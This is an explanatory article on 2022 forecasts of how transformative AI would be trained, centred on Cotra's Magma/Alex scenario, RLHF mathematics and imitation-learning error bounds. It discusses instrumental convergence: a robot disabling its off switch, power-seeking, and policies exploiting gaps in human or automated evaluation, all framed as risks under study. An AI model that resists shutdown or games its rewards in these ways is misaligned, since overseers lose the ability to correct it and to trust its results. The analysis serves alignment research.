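# The pretrain-then-reinforce scenario in 2022 forecasts of transformative AI

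## Pretrained models, reinforcement learning and the older risk arguments

Transformative AI is a forecaster's term for artificial intelligence powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), ties the term to one cause, an explosion in science and technology once AI systems do the research themselves. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky used it in much the same way and called the research-automating system PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, he thought PASTA more likely than not to arrive this century, with a better than 10% chance within about 15 years. The term describes what such a system would do to the world and leaves open how it would work inside, including whether it would have goals.

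In 2022 several writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, examined the problem under one assumption about how transformative AI would be built. Developers would first train a large neural network to predict data, then train it further with rewards on many real tasks. Cotra called her version "human feedback on diverse tasks". Ngo, Chan and Mindermann assumed nearly the same method in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). They and Cotra concluded that a system built this way could well end up seeking power at humanity's expense. Their reasoning combines the training methods of modern machine learning with an older argument about goal-seeking machines.

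### Prediction, imitation and reward

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters a little at a time so that the outputs score better by some measure. The three training methods that matter here use different measures, and chess can illustrate all three.

Pretraining uses prediction. For a language model, developers cut a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then raises the probability of the token that really did come next, by lowering a quantity known as the loss:

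$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $p_\theta$ for the probability the network gives that token given the earlier tokens. Suppose the text is a database of chess games, with each move as one token. If the network gives probability 0.5 to the move Black played, the loss on that token is about 0.69. At probability 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. Training makes the network better at predicting Black's move even if the move was a blunder.

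According to Cotra, learning to predict text can produce intelligent behavior when the text is varied and the predictions must be accurate. A network can predict one narrow kind of text by memorizing it, and can do passably on many kinds with crude statistics. To predict many kinds very well, it has to learn deeper regularities, such as how causes lead to effects or how people tend to react, and these also apply to situations outside the training data. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM began as base models. Base models are awkward to use because they continue the text they are given. Given a question, a base model may well supply four more, since lists of questions are common on the web.

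Imitation learning, also known as behavioral cloning, applies the same training method to actions. Developers record what a demonstrator saw and did, then train the network to give high probability to the same action in the same situation. In chess, they might collect one grandmaster's games and train the network to map each position to the grandmaster's move. The network still receives no reward, for winning or anything else. Pretraining on human text is in a sense also imitation, since writing is something people do and the network learns to predict what many writers wrote. Developers have also used imitation as a first step before reward-based training, as with AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft.

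Reinforcement learning (RL) lets the network act and scores what happens. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy, usually written $\pi$. Cotra divides the process into episodes, and each episode into timesteps. At a timestep the policy receives an observation, takes an action, receives a new observation and sometimes receives a reward, which is just a number. In chess an episode is one game, a timestep is one of the policy's moves, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. Training pushes the policy toward actions with a high return:

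$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at timestep $k$, $T$ is the last timestep of the episode, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a win 40 moves away contributes about 0.67 to the return of the current move.

So under RL, an early pawn move can gain probability because of a checkmate much later. The policy learns from games it plays itself, so this can happen even if no human ever played the move. Prediction and imitation don't work this way, because they score each output against a fixed record rather than by what follows from it.

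### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A program can compute the reward for a game of chess, but nobody has one that computes whether an essay is helpful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead uses a model of human judgment to supply the reward. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, whose answers people preferred to GPT-3's. The OpenAI team noted that predicting the next token of a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They hired 40 contractors and worked in three stages.

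The first stage was imitation learning. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, using about 13,000 training prompts.

In the second stage the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. A reward model is a second network, $r_\phi(x, y)$, with parameters $\phi$, which takes a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ and returns a score. The usual way to fit it treats the gap between two scores as a prediction about which reply a person will pick:

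$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2))}}$$

A gap of 1 between two replies' scores corresponds to a 73% chance that the person picks the higher-scoring one. Training adjusts $\phi$ to maximize the probability of the choices people made. The score therefore estimates human approval, which can differ from quality. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a model can earn a high score with answers that merely look good.

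The third stage is RL proper, on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. An episode is short: one prompt, one reply, one score from the reward model. In its standard form the training seeks the parameters $\theta$ that maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

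$D$ is the collection of prompts, $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ is the spread of probabilities that the policy in training gives to possible replies, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, so the first term is the average score. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old:

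$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Casper and colleagues write the penalty more generally and use a divergence of this kind as their example.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, the starting model gives each a probability of 0.5, and their scores are 1 and 0. Moving the better reply to 0.9 raises the average score by 0.4 and produces a divergence of about 0.37. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty for that divergence is about 0.04, so the move is well worth making. At $\beta = 2$ the penalty is about 0.74, so the policy does better to stay closer to the starting model. In general, the best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$, which is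 the starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the score. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further reward can move the model from the text predictor it began as.

### The argument about goal-seeking machines

The older argument for worrying about AI does not depend on any of these methods. Steve Omohundro presented an early version at a conference on artificial general intelligence in March 2008. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) was a chess-playing robot, which he chose because it sounded harmless. A robot that has been switched off can't play chess, so any action that lets someone switch it off is bad by the robot's own values, and a capable enough robot will act to prevent it. The same reasoning leads it to gather resources, improve its own software and protect its goal from alteration. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) remarked that his nine-year-old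 nephew easily followed the logic.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals make success more likely for many final goals and in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. A machine built only to calculate digits of pi would have a reason to acquire computers without limit and, if it could, to remove anyone likely to interfere. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns without any such urge, because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with their other goals.

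In the best-known version, Stuart Russell's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016) imagines a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has an incentive to disable its off switch. Russell defended the example in a 2019 online exchange, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, by treating it as a small decision problem. The robot earns reward only for delivering coffee, there is some probability that a human will switch it off, and it has a button that disables the human.

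If the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, the chance of a switch-off is $p$, and pressing the button subtracts $c$, then leaving the human alone is worth $1 - p$ and pressing is worth $1 - c$. The robot therefore presses whenever $c$ is smaller than $p$. In Russell's setup $c$ is zero, so the robot presses if there is any chance of a switch-off.

His opponents mostly attacked $c$. The neuroscientist Tony Zador replied that people would retaliate, so aggression would be a risky way to get coffee. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, said that only very foolish engineers would leave safeguards out of the objective, and that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to protect itself. Russell answered that companies already deploy powerful systems with the wrong objective, and pointed to LeCun's own remark that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks. LeCun's point about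 the delivered coffee limits the argument. Bostrom's case for self-preservation likewise depends on a goal that extends some way into the future, and a system has more reason to protect itself the further its goal extends.

Theorists have since tried to formalize this reasoning. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyzes a robot that can disable its own off switch, which a human can press. A robot that takes its reward function for granted has an incentive to disable the switch, unless the human is perfectly rational. A robot that is unsure what the human wants, and treats the human's choice as evidence of it, can have reason to leave the switch alone. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a broad class of environments, optimal policies for randomly chosen reward functions tend to move toward states that keep many options valuable. Ngo and colleagues cite this result as a formal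 statement of instrumental convergence. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad disputes how much such results establish and raises five challenges to the leading ones.

Both sides of this dispute assumed a machine that compares the consequences of its options and picks the one that best serves its objective. Omohundro built this assumption into his definition of an intelligent system, as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. He also argued that machines would come to fit this definition. A system with circular preferences, which prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, will travel in circles and waste its resources, and a system able to rewrite itself would remove such faults. But this argument already assumes that the system has a goal its resources serve.

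Karnofsky preferred the word "aim" to avoid suggesting feelings. The chess computer Deep Blue aimed at checkmate in the sense that it calculated where moves would lead and favored the ones that led to checkmate. The older argument assumes a system that chooses its actions for their consequences, in pursuit of a goal. Without that assumption, $p$ and $c$ do not enter the calculation.

### Why GPT-3 seemed not to fit

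In the 2010s it seemed reasonable to assume, as the older risk arguments did, that advanced AI would seek goals. Reinforcement learning was a leading approach among people who hoped to build general AI, and a policy trained to win games is plausibly a goal-seeking system. Then in 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which had learned by predicting text and could write passable essays and computer code.

Nothing in GPT-3's training resembled the coffee problem. The model learned to predict text that already existed, and its predictions didn't affect what it read next, so training could not favor a prediction for its consequences. Because the loss applied to tokens in a fixed record, shutting the model down mid-sentence would not leave any objective of its own unfulfilled. GPT-3 could still write about goals. Depending on whose side of a story it was given, it might work out how a smuggler could get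 past border guards or how a guard could catch the smuggler. These goals came from the prompt and disappeared when the prompt changed. The philosopher David Chalmers compared GPT-3 to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents.

As of early 2022, RLHF had not obviously changed this. InstructGPT's training rewarded each reply separately, so the model got little training in steering a long chain of events, and the KL penalty kept it close to the original predictor.

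Even then, a programmer could ask a language model for a plan, carry out the first step, report the result and ask again, and the combination would pursue a goal whether or not the model itself had one. In a later revision of their paper, Ngo and colleagues mention AutoGPT, a 2023 program that worked roughly like this. The older argument's premise that AI systems pursue goals could therefore hold without any reinforcement learning, though the goal would be in a prompt that people can read and edit.

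By 2022, breadth and goal-seeking seemed to belong to different kinds of AI system. Cotra observed that game-playing systems such as AlphaStar had arguably memorized large numbers of specific move sequences, whereas GPT-3 and PaLM responded fairly sensibly to unfamiliar instructions. The game-playing systems pursued victory but could do little else. Forecasters had to decide which kind the first systems to automate research would resemble. If training on prediction alone could produce such systems, much of the older literature described a machine nobody was going to build. But if developers had to reward models for getting results in the world, the resulting systems might combine goal-seeking with GPT-3's breadth of knowledge. Cotra and Ngo both built their forecasts on that second possibility.

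## The training recipe the 2022 forecasts assumed

Cotra set out her July 2022 forecast as a story about an imaginary company, Magma, that trains a single model, Alex, to work as a remote researcher. By the end of training, Alex should be able to do whatever a scientist could do on an ordinary computer, such as searching the web, answering email, using design software, writing code and training other machine-learning models. To keep the story concrete, Cotra gave Alex the same interface a person has. Alex receives an image of the screen and responds with a keystroke or a mouse click.

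Cotra simplified the scenario in other ways too. Magma trains Alex in one giant run that starts from an untrained network instead of reusing earlier models. During the "lab" phase, Alex runs only on Magma's servers. Magma then releases many copies onto the internet to do research, in a world that AI has not yet changed much. It keeps training them on results such as the efficiency of the chips they design or the money they earn for the company. Alex is also a generalist. Cotra set aside Eric Drexler's alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, in which many specialized systems divide the work and none can plan well outside its own field.

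Ajeya Cotra's 2022 recipe, human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT), trains one network to master many difficult tasks at once through reinforcement learning (RL) on "human feedback and other metrics of performance". The network first learns by prediction and imitation, so that it is capable enough for RL to work.

### From prediction to reward

Magma first trains Alex to predict what comes next in a wide variety of data, including text and video. Cotra expected this to make Alex more adaptable than GPT-3 or PaLM, because Alex is a more powerful model and its data are more varied and harder to predict. At this stage, Magma has not yet trained Alex to carry out tasks.

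Magma next trains Alex to imitate people. It shows Alex a sequence of screens and trains it to produce the keystroke or click that a person produced in the same situation. Cotra suggested that the data might come from screen recordings and keystroke logs on Magma employees' laptops. She wanted this stage only to get Alex to do roughly the sorts of things people do at a computer. RL depends on this because an untrained policy would almost never finish a task and earn a reward to learn from. On a keyboard with 50 keys, random typing would produce a given ten-character command about once in $10^{17}$ tries.

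Magma then turns to RL. Its engineers put together a curriculum of tasks from many domains, chosen so that the skills will carry over to unfamiliar research problems. Cotra gave five examples.

| Task | What determines the reward |
|---|---|
| Math puzzles, such as Olympiad problems | How quickly Alex answers, and how close to correct people judge the answer to be |
| Games, such as chess, StarCraft and poker | The score or the chance of winning, and whether the play looks sensible to experts; a win by cheating may earn much less than an honest loss |
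| Writing software | How efficiently the code runs, what bugs a compiler or a human reviewer finds, and what reviewers think of the style |
| Answering questions | Whether evaluators believe the answer is truthful and helpful, with negative reward for answers they think false, overconfident or unhelpful |
| Business advice | How promising the ideas sound and how things go when people try them, with negative reward for illegal or immoral plans |

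People's judgment plays some part in all five, though for a game the evaluators might simply use the final score. Cotra compared this to a boss who judges an employee's work largely by sales figures. The reward for business advice depends partly on what happens after somebody follows it, which might take months to find out.

### One software task, from screen to update

We can work out from Cotra's definitions how a single task would go, though she did not follow one all the way through. Suppose Magma asks Alex for a program that finds duplicate records in a customer database. The first observation is a screen with the instructions next to an empty file. Alex's policy assigns a probability to every key, and the computer picks one at random according to those probabilities, say "d". The next observation is the same screen with a "d" in the file. This completes one timestep, for which Alex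 receives no reward.

About 1,500 timesteps later, Alex runs the program and gets an error message. The message is an observation and carries no reward, but Alex can use it to find the bug. Alex submits the program at timestep 2,000, and the episode ends.

Magma now scores the result. Say a program earns 0.5 for passing its automated tests and up to 0.3 for speed, and a human reviewer can add up to 0.2 for style. Alex's program passes the tests (0.5), runs slowly (0.1) and reads well (0.2), for a total of 0.8. Alex's earlier attempts at similar tasks averaged 0.6.

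Magma then adjusts Alex's parameters by gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks. Cotra did not name an RL algorithm. In one simple family, called policy-gradient methods, the adjustment is proportional to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{2000} \big(G_t - \bar{G}\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \ldots, o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and action at timestep $t$, $G_t$ is the return from then on, and $\bar{G}$ is the average return on such tasks. Moving the parameters in the direction of the gradient term makes the keystroke $a_t$ more likely. If we ignore discounting, $G_t - \bar{G}$ is 0.2 at every timestep, so the update makes all 2,000 keystrokes a little more likely in similar situations. A total score of 0.4 would have made them all less likely.

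The update treats the keystrokes that caused the error the same way as the ones that fixed it. Useful keystrokes get reinforced more than harmful ones only over many episodes, because they appear more often in successful attempts. Discounting makes long tasks even harder. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 2,000 timesteps away is discounted to about two billionths of its value, so it would have almost no effect on how Alex starts the program. At $\gamma = 0.9999$, the reward keeps about 82% of its value.

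The score also reflects only what the tests and the reviewer catch. If both miss a bug, the update reinforces the buggy program just as it would a sound one. Much of Cotra's argument about takeover starts from this gap between what evaluators reward and what they want.

### Why Cotra called it a baseline

Cotra called the recipe "baseline" HFDT because developers had already used each of its ingredients to train leading models. They had trained GPT-3, PaLM and the image generator DALL-E by prediction, and had begun AlphaStar's training with imitation. They had used RLHF to make models follow instructions, search the web for answers and navigate a virtual environment. RL from automated rewards was older and had produced many game-playing bots. To train Alex, Magma would need harder and more varied tasks, more and better data, and a larger network, perhaps with a different architecture. Cotra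 thought a team with a suitable untrained network, enough computing power and the money to hire a huge amount of human labor could plausibly start right away.

Those are big conditions, and Cotra acknowledged that the recipe might not work at all. The model it required could be far too expensive, or developers might not come up with tasks that were difficult and varied enough.

She also left out some methods because nobody had yet used them successfully to train a leading model. One was feedback on a model's internal computation rather than on its actions and their results. If researchers could read a model's "inner thoughts", they could reward or penalize them. They could also add a term to the loss that, for example, penalizes a model for taking a long time to answer, on the theory that lying takes longer than telling the truth.

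Cotra also excluded advanced forms of debate and amplification, which are meant to let human supervisors keep up with models that know more than they do. Both methods break a claim that people can't easily judge into smaller claims, and break those down again, until each is easy to judge. The boundary is fuzzy, and Cotra conceded that WebGPT, which answers questions by searching the web, could count as a simple kind of amplification because it lets people put questions to an AI.

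In the *Appendices* to her essay, Cotra explained why she didn't count on the advanced forms. The only systematic experiment on debate that she knew of, which used people in place of models, found that dishonest debaters often had a way to win. Even a version that worked might need more computation or data than HFDT, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to cut corners. Many researchers were working on these methods because they might be safer. The baseline describes what a company would do if it chose the easiest route and, as Cotra also assumed, took only obvious safety measures.

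### Ngo's two versions

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, published his own account in August 2022. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, he said the original arguments about AI risk were very abstract, which he thought reasonable because people had worked them out before the deep learning revolution. He wanted to see how concrete he could make the claim that an AI system might learn the wrong goals. So he imagined a large network in training and asked what would push it toward or away from the goals people intended as it became more capable.

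The August version describes a single network with a prediction head and an action head, each a final set of layers that produces one kind of output. The prediction head guesses what the network will observe next, and the action head chooses what to do. Because both heads use the same underlying layers, what the network learns about the world from prediction is available when it acts. Rewards come from people and automated evaluations. Ngo offered this process as an illustration.

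Ngo's later paper with Chan and Mindermann is closer to what companies were doing at the time. They assume that developers pretrain one large model on text and possibly other kinds of data, then fine-tune it with RLHF on a wide range of computer-based tasks. The RL is "model-free", meaning the policy chooses actions directly, without a separate component that predicts their consequences. The setup draws on GPT-4, DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow and ACT-1, a system for operating software built by the startup Adept. They assume a policy far more capable than any of these.

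This recipe has no separate imitation stage. It also assumes, as a simplification, that training stops when developers release the model, which makes it easier to analyze how a policy behaves in new situations. Alex, by contrast, keeps learning from its work after release.

The more important difference is that Cotra and the August version base reward on a mix of human judgments and automated scores, while the later paper takes its whole reward function from human feedback. That fits its emphasis on how a policy might exploit human mistakes, but it covers fewer of the ways developers might train such a system. Ngo and colleagues expected much the same analysis to apply to several related methods, including RL with explicit planning and rewards inferred from people's behavior, though they did not analyze these cases in detail.

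### How much confidence the forecasters had in it

Cotra thought the exact story of Magma and Alex was very unlikely. In what she called her mainline view, progress would be slower, different models would specialize in different work, and there would be no clear line between training a model and deploying it. The first transformative systems would have years of experience gained through predecessors already in use. She told the simpler story because it made her argument easier to explain and she thought the argument would mostly apply to the messier cases too. She had also talked to researchers who found the simple scenario more likely than she did but worried less about its outcome.

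She thought transformative AI had more than a 5% chance of arriving within ten years (by mid-2032). That figure applies however it is built, but she thought the sooner it arrived, the more likely developers were to have built it in roughly this way.

Cotra gave no probability that the recipe would work. She instead assumed that "HFDT scales far", meaning that developers could keep the same basic strategy, train larger and larger models on more and harder tasks, and eventually get models able to advance science and technology on their own. She thought this plausible enough to examine but said she would not defend it in the essay. Her conclusion about takeover therefore depends on this assumption. If HFDT could never produce a model like Alex, we could learn little about the future from her reasoning, even if it were sound.

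A machine-learning PhD student at Cambridge took up that point in the online discussion of the essay. The student put the chance that baseline HFDT would lead to PASTA, the research-automating system Karnofsky described, at about zero, and believed that most researchers in the field would agree. HFDT might well automate parts of research, such as drafting papers or running a laboratory robot under controlled conditions. But PASTA would also have to come up with hypotheses and experiments, decide which to pursue, and judge the finished work, all without human help. People find it hard to give good feedback on these tasks, rewards are rare, and an episode might last a very long time. RLHF had worked in constrained settings with short episodes and frequent, accurate feedback, and it did much worse when feedback was sparse.

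The duplicate-records program illustrates the difficulty. A research project might take millions of keystrokes before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, and Magma would then have only a single number for grading all of them.

One person who replied worked at OpenAI and had never knowingly met a machine-learning researcher with this view, but admitted that working there biased their sample. Another thought the student was mostly expecting hard tasks to stay hard, and pointed out that in fields like math, checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. A third noted that the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, was only five years old. When it was new, someone could have used the same reasoning to list things language models would never do, many of which they were now doing.

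The student answered that, by this argument, nothing would ever need a breakthrough. The original transformer paper had at least shown a large model doing much better than a small one, whereas the early work on RLHF gave no similar sign that scale would solve the problems of sparse rewards or long episodes. The person who had brought up the transformer agreed that breakthroughs might be necessary, but thought they might not change Cotra's general picture.

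### How laboratories trained models in 2025 and 2026

Operator, an agent that OpenAI released in January 2025 to carry out tasks in a web browser, came close to Cotra's description. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the model looks at screenshots and uses a cursor and keyboard. OpenAI built it on GPT-4o, which it had already trained, and used supervised learning to teach it to read screens and click accurately. The training data included demonstrations by human trainers solving tasks on a computer. RL then improved the model's reasoning and its ability to correct errors and handle unexpected events. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent*, a post published alongside the release, explains that using a screen, cursor and keyboard as people do lets the model carry out digital tasks without a special connection to each operating system or website.

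Cotra had said in a footnote that real systems would probably use formats better suited to machines than screenshots and keystrokes. OpenAI's tests support her. Operator created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, compared with 86% for GPT-4o. It never found an API key (a kind of password for software) stored on a computer, while GPT-4o found one in 32% of attempts. OpenAI blamed Operator's visual input and cursor control. The model tended to read long strings of characters off the screen, getting some of them wrong, instead of copying and pasting them.

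Training in stages was still the norm in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes pretraining followed by further training to make the model an assistant with particular values. Anthropic also hires crowd workers for tasks that include choosing between responses, so human feedback is still used. But Opus 5's training data included synthetic data from other models, and Operator started from GPT-4o, so neither came from a self-contained run like the one that produces Alex. In this respect both are closer to Cotra's mainline view, in which each system builds on the ones before it.

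The biggest departure from the recipe is the source of the rewards. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the method behind R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. For an experimental version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied RL directly to a base model, with no imitation stage. The rewards came from simple rules. A program compared the model's answer to a math problem with the known answer, or ran its code against a set of tests, and another rule rewarded the correct format. During training, the model's accuracy on a US high-school math competition rose from about 16% to 71%. DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model for R1-Zero because it expected the policy to find ways to exploit one. For the finished R1, it added some imitation and rewards based on human preferences.

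R1-Zero falls outside HFDT as Cotra defined it, because she listed training on fully automated rewards as a separate approach. R1 fits her definition better. OpenAI's description of Operator's training and Anthropic's description of Opus 5's training do not specify how much of the reward came from people and how much from programs.

Cotra expected automated rewards to play a part, and mentioned checking whether code compiles. She concentrated on human feedback because that was where researchers disagreed. Many of them already accepted that fully automated rewards carried a high risk of misalignment, and hoped human feedback would be an improvement. By that reasoning, a shift toward automatic checking is not reassuring. A model can't flatter a checking program, but it can still exploit gaps in the program's tests.

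DeepSeek's results also count against part of the Cambridge student's objection. R1-Zero improved a great deal even though it wrote out long chains of reasoning and got its reward only at the end. It improved in a field where checking is easier than solving, the kind one of the replies had pointed to.

Models have also gone well beyond drafting papers in open-ended research, which is a harder test. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had spent more than a week on largely autonomous research in genomics. With only high-level human input, it combined data on millions of cells from 138 animal species, then designed and trained a model to recognize cells that play the same role in distantly related animals. The model outperformed one recently published in *Science* and was 100 times smaller. An estimate of approximately zero now looks much too low. A month later, however, Anthropic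 still judged Opus 5, whose abilities in AI research were comparable to those of Mythos 5, "not close to substituting" for its own research scientists and engineers.

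## Why imitation was expected to fall short on long and superhuman tasks

In Cotra's story, Magma trains Alex to imitate people and then switches to reinforcement learning (RL). If Magma had instead kept training Alex only to imitate recordings of its employees, it would never have had to score Alex's results, and Alex would have had no reward to exploit.

Forecasters expected developers to go beyond imitation for three reasons. Human demonstrations cannot show work better than any person can do. An imitator's small errors can add up over a long task. And companies want results, so they will probably train models on results. These reasons are distinct, because practice can correct compounding errors without any reward, and a company that cares about results may use rewards even where imitation works well.

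### The limit set by human demonstrations

A network that perfectly imitated a chess grandmaster would play exactly as well as the grandmaster, blunders included. It is trained to match the recorded moves, so a better move counts as an error. The Go program AlphaGo started from human games and then improved by RL, playing against itself. In 2016 it played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators at first took for a mistake, and that a pure imitator would hardly ever have chosen.

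Cotra assumed that Magma wanted models far more capable than people, able to reach ambitious goals in ways that people can't anticipate. She contrasted Alex with a merely "quite powerful" model that does what a person would do in each situation.

Imitators can sometimes outperform the people they imitate, though. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained networks only to predict the moves of fairly weak chess players, and some of the networks played better than anyone in their training data. The improvement came from lowering the temperature, a setting $\tau$ that changes how a network picks among its options. A move with probability $p$ gets a new probability proportional to $p^{1/\tau}$, so temperatures below 1 favor moves that were already likely.

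Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, and the other 60% split evenly among six bad ones. A model that imitates them exactly finds the best move 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature to $\tau = 0.5$ raises that to 73%, and near zero the model almost always finds it, because each bad move is less common than the best one. But if the other 60% all choose the same bad move, lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the best move's share from 40% to 31%. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that the gain depended on diversity in the data. The method can collect the best of what many people know, but it wouldn't find AlphaGo's move, which hardly anyone would have played.

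Developers can also attach results to the records. The Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns by prediction from sequences of situations, actions and the returns that followed. To use it, a developer specifies a high return and has the network predict the action that goes with it. In chess, this amounts to predicting the next move of a player who is going to win. By Bayes' rule,

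$$P(\text{move} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{P(\text{move})\; P(\text{win} \mid \text{move})}{P(\text{win})}$$

Say players choose a cautious move 90% of the time and win 30% of those games, and choose a bold move 10% of the time and win 60% of those. Conditioning on a win raises the bold move's probability from 10% to 18%. RL with a reward for winning, and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, would push it toward 100%. Conditioning multiplies each move's starting probability by its win rate and rescales the results to sum to 1. The best policy under the KL penalty in RLHF has a similar form, with the starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the score. Changing the penalty adjusts how strongly that factor favors high scores, but conditioning on a win has no such adjustment. A move that people almost never make will usually stay rare after conditioning, and a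 network conditioned on a return higher than any in its data has to extrapolate.

Ngo discussed this kind of training in a footnote to his August 2022 version. He wrote that the line between supervised learning and RL can be very blurry, for example when developers condition on high-reward outcomes or give some recorded examples more weight than others. He therefore thought it far from clear that avoiding RL would make a big difference to alignment, except by slowing progress in capabilities. That seems right about the example above, where the network favors the bold move because of where it leads, even though nobody rewarded the network.

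Another way around the limit is to improve the demonstrator. In iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano proposed, a person works with copies of a model that imitates them. Suppose the person can do an hour of work on a question. If ten copies each take an hour-long piece of a harder question, the team does roughly ten hours of work, and developers train the next model to imitate the team. Ten copies of that model can then help produce a demonstration that takes about a hundred hours of work. The scheme depends on splitting hard questions into pieces, and on the person catching the copies' mistakes before the next model learns them.

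Transformative AI may not require better-than-human work. Cotra imagined Magma releasing hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex, each able to write hundreds of lines of code in a few minutes. That many copies of a competent engineer, working that fast, would greatly speed up research even if none of them had an idea that the engineer couldn't have. So the shortage of superhuman demonstrations is a good reason to expect developers to use RL on the hardest problems, but a weaker reason to think imitation couldn't produce a transformative system.

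### How small errors compound

Unlike a wrong answer in ordinary prediction, an agent's wrong action changes the situation it faces next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this can make an imitator's expected number of mistakes grow with the square of the task's length.

To state the result, let each of $T$ steps cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be a policy's expected total cost. The expert's policy is $\pi^*$ and the imitator's is $\hat\pi$. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the imitator departs from the expert's action, averaged over the situations the expert meets. Then

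$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The proof is short if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Until its first error, the imitator meets the same situations as the expert and pays the same costs. Write $\epsilon_i$ for the chance of an error at step $i$ on the expert's path. The chance that the imitator has made an error by step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_1 + \cdots + \epsilon_t$, since the chance that at least one of several things happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. That sum is at most $T\epsilon$. Now assume the worst, that after one error the imitator pays 1 at every step while the expert pays nothing. Adding up the extra cost over all the steps gives

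$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\epsilon_i \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} T\epsilon \;=\; T^2\epsilon$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound for a 100-step task is 10, a tenth of the worst possible total. For a 1,000-step task the bound is 1,000, which the imitator can't exceed even if it fails at every step, so the guarantee is worthless.

A bound can of course be far more pessimistic than what happens. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give an example from Matti Kääriäinen in which the growth is real. A network learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but when it runs on its own it has to use its own previous answer. Keeping track of whether a light is on or off works like this. If you miss one flip of the switch, you are wrong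 from then on, until you happen to miss another. The expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

| Steps | Bound on extra cost, with $\epsilon = 0.001$ | Largest possible cost | Expected mistakes in Kääriäinen's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100 | about 5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 284 |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | about 755 |

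The last row has as many steps as the duplicate-records program that Alex typed. To keep that row's bound at 20, an imitator could make at most one error in 200,000 keystrokes.

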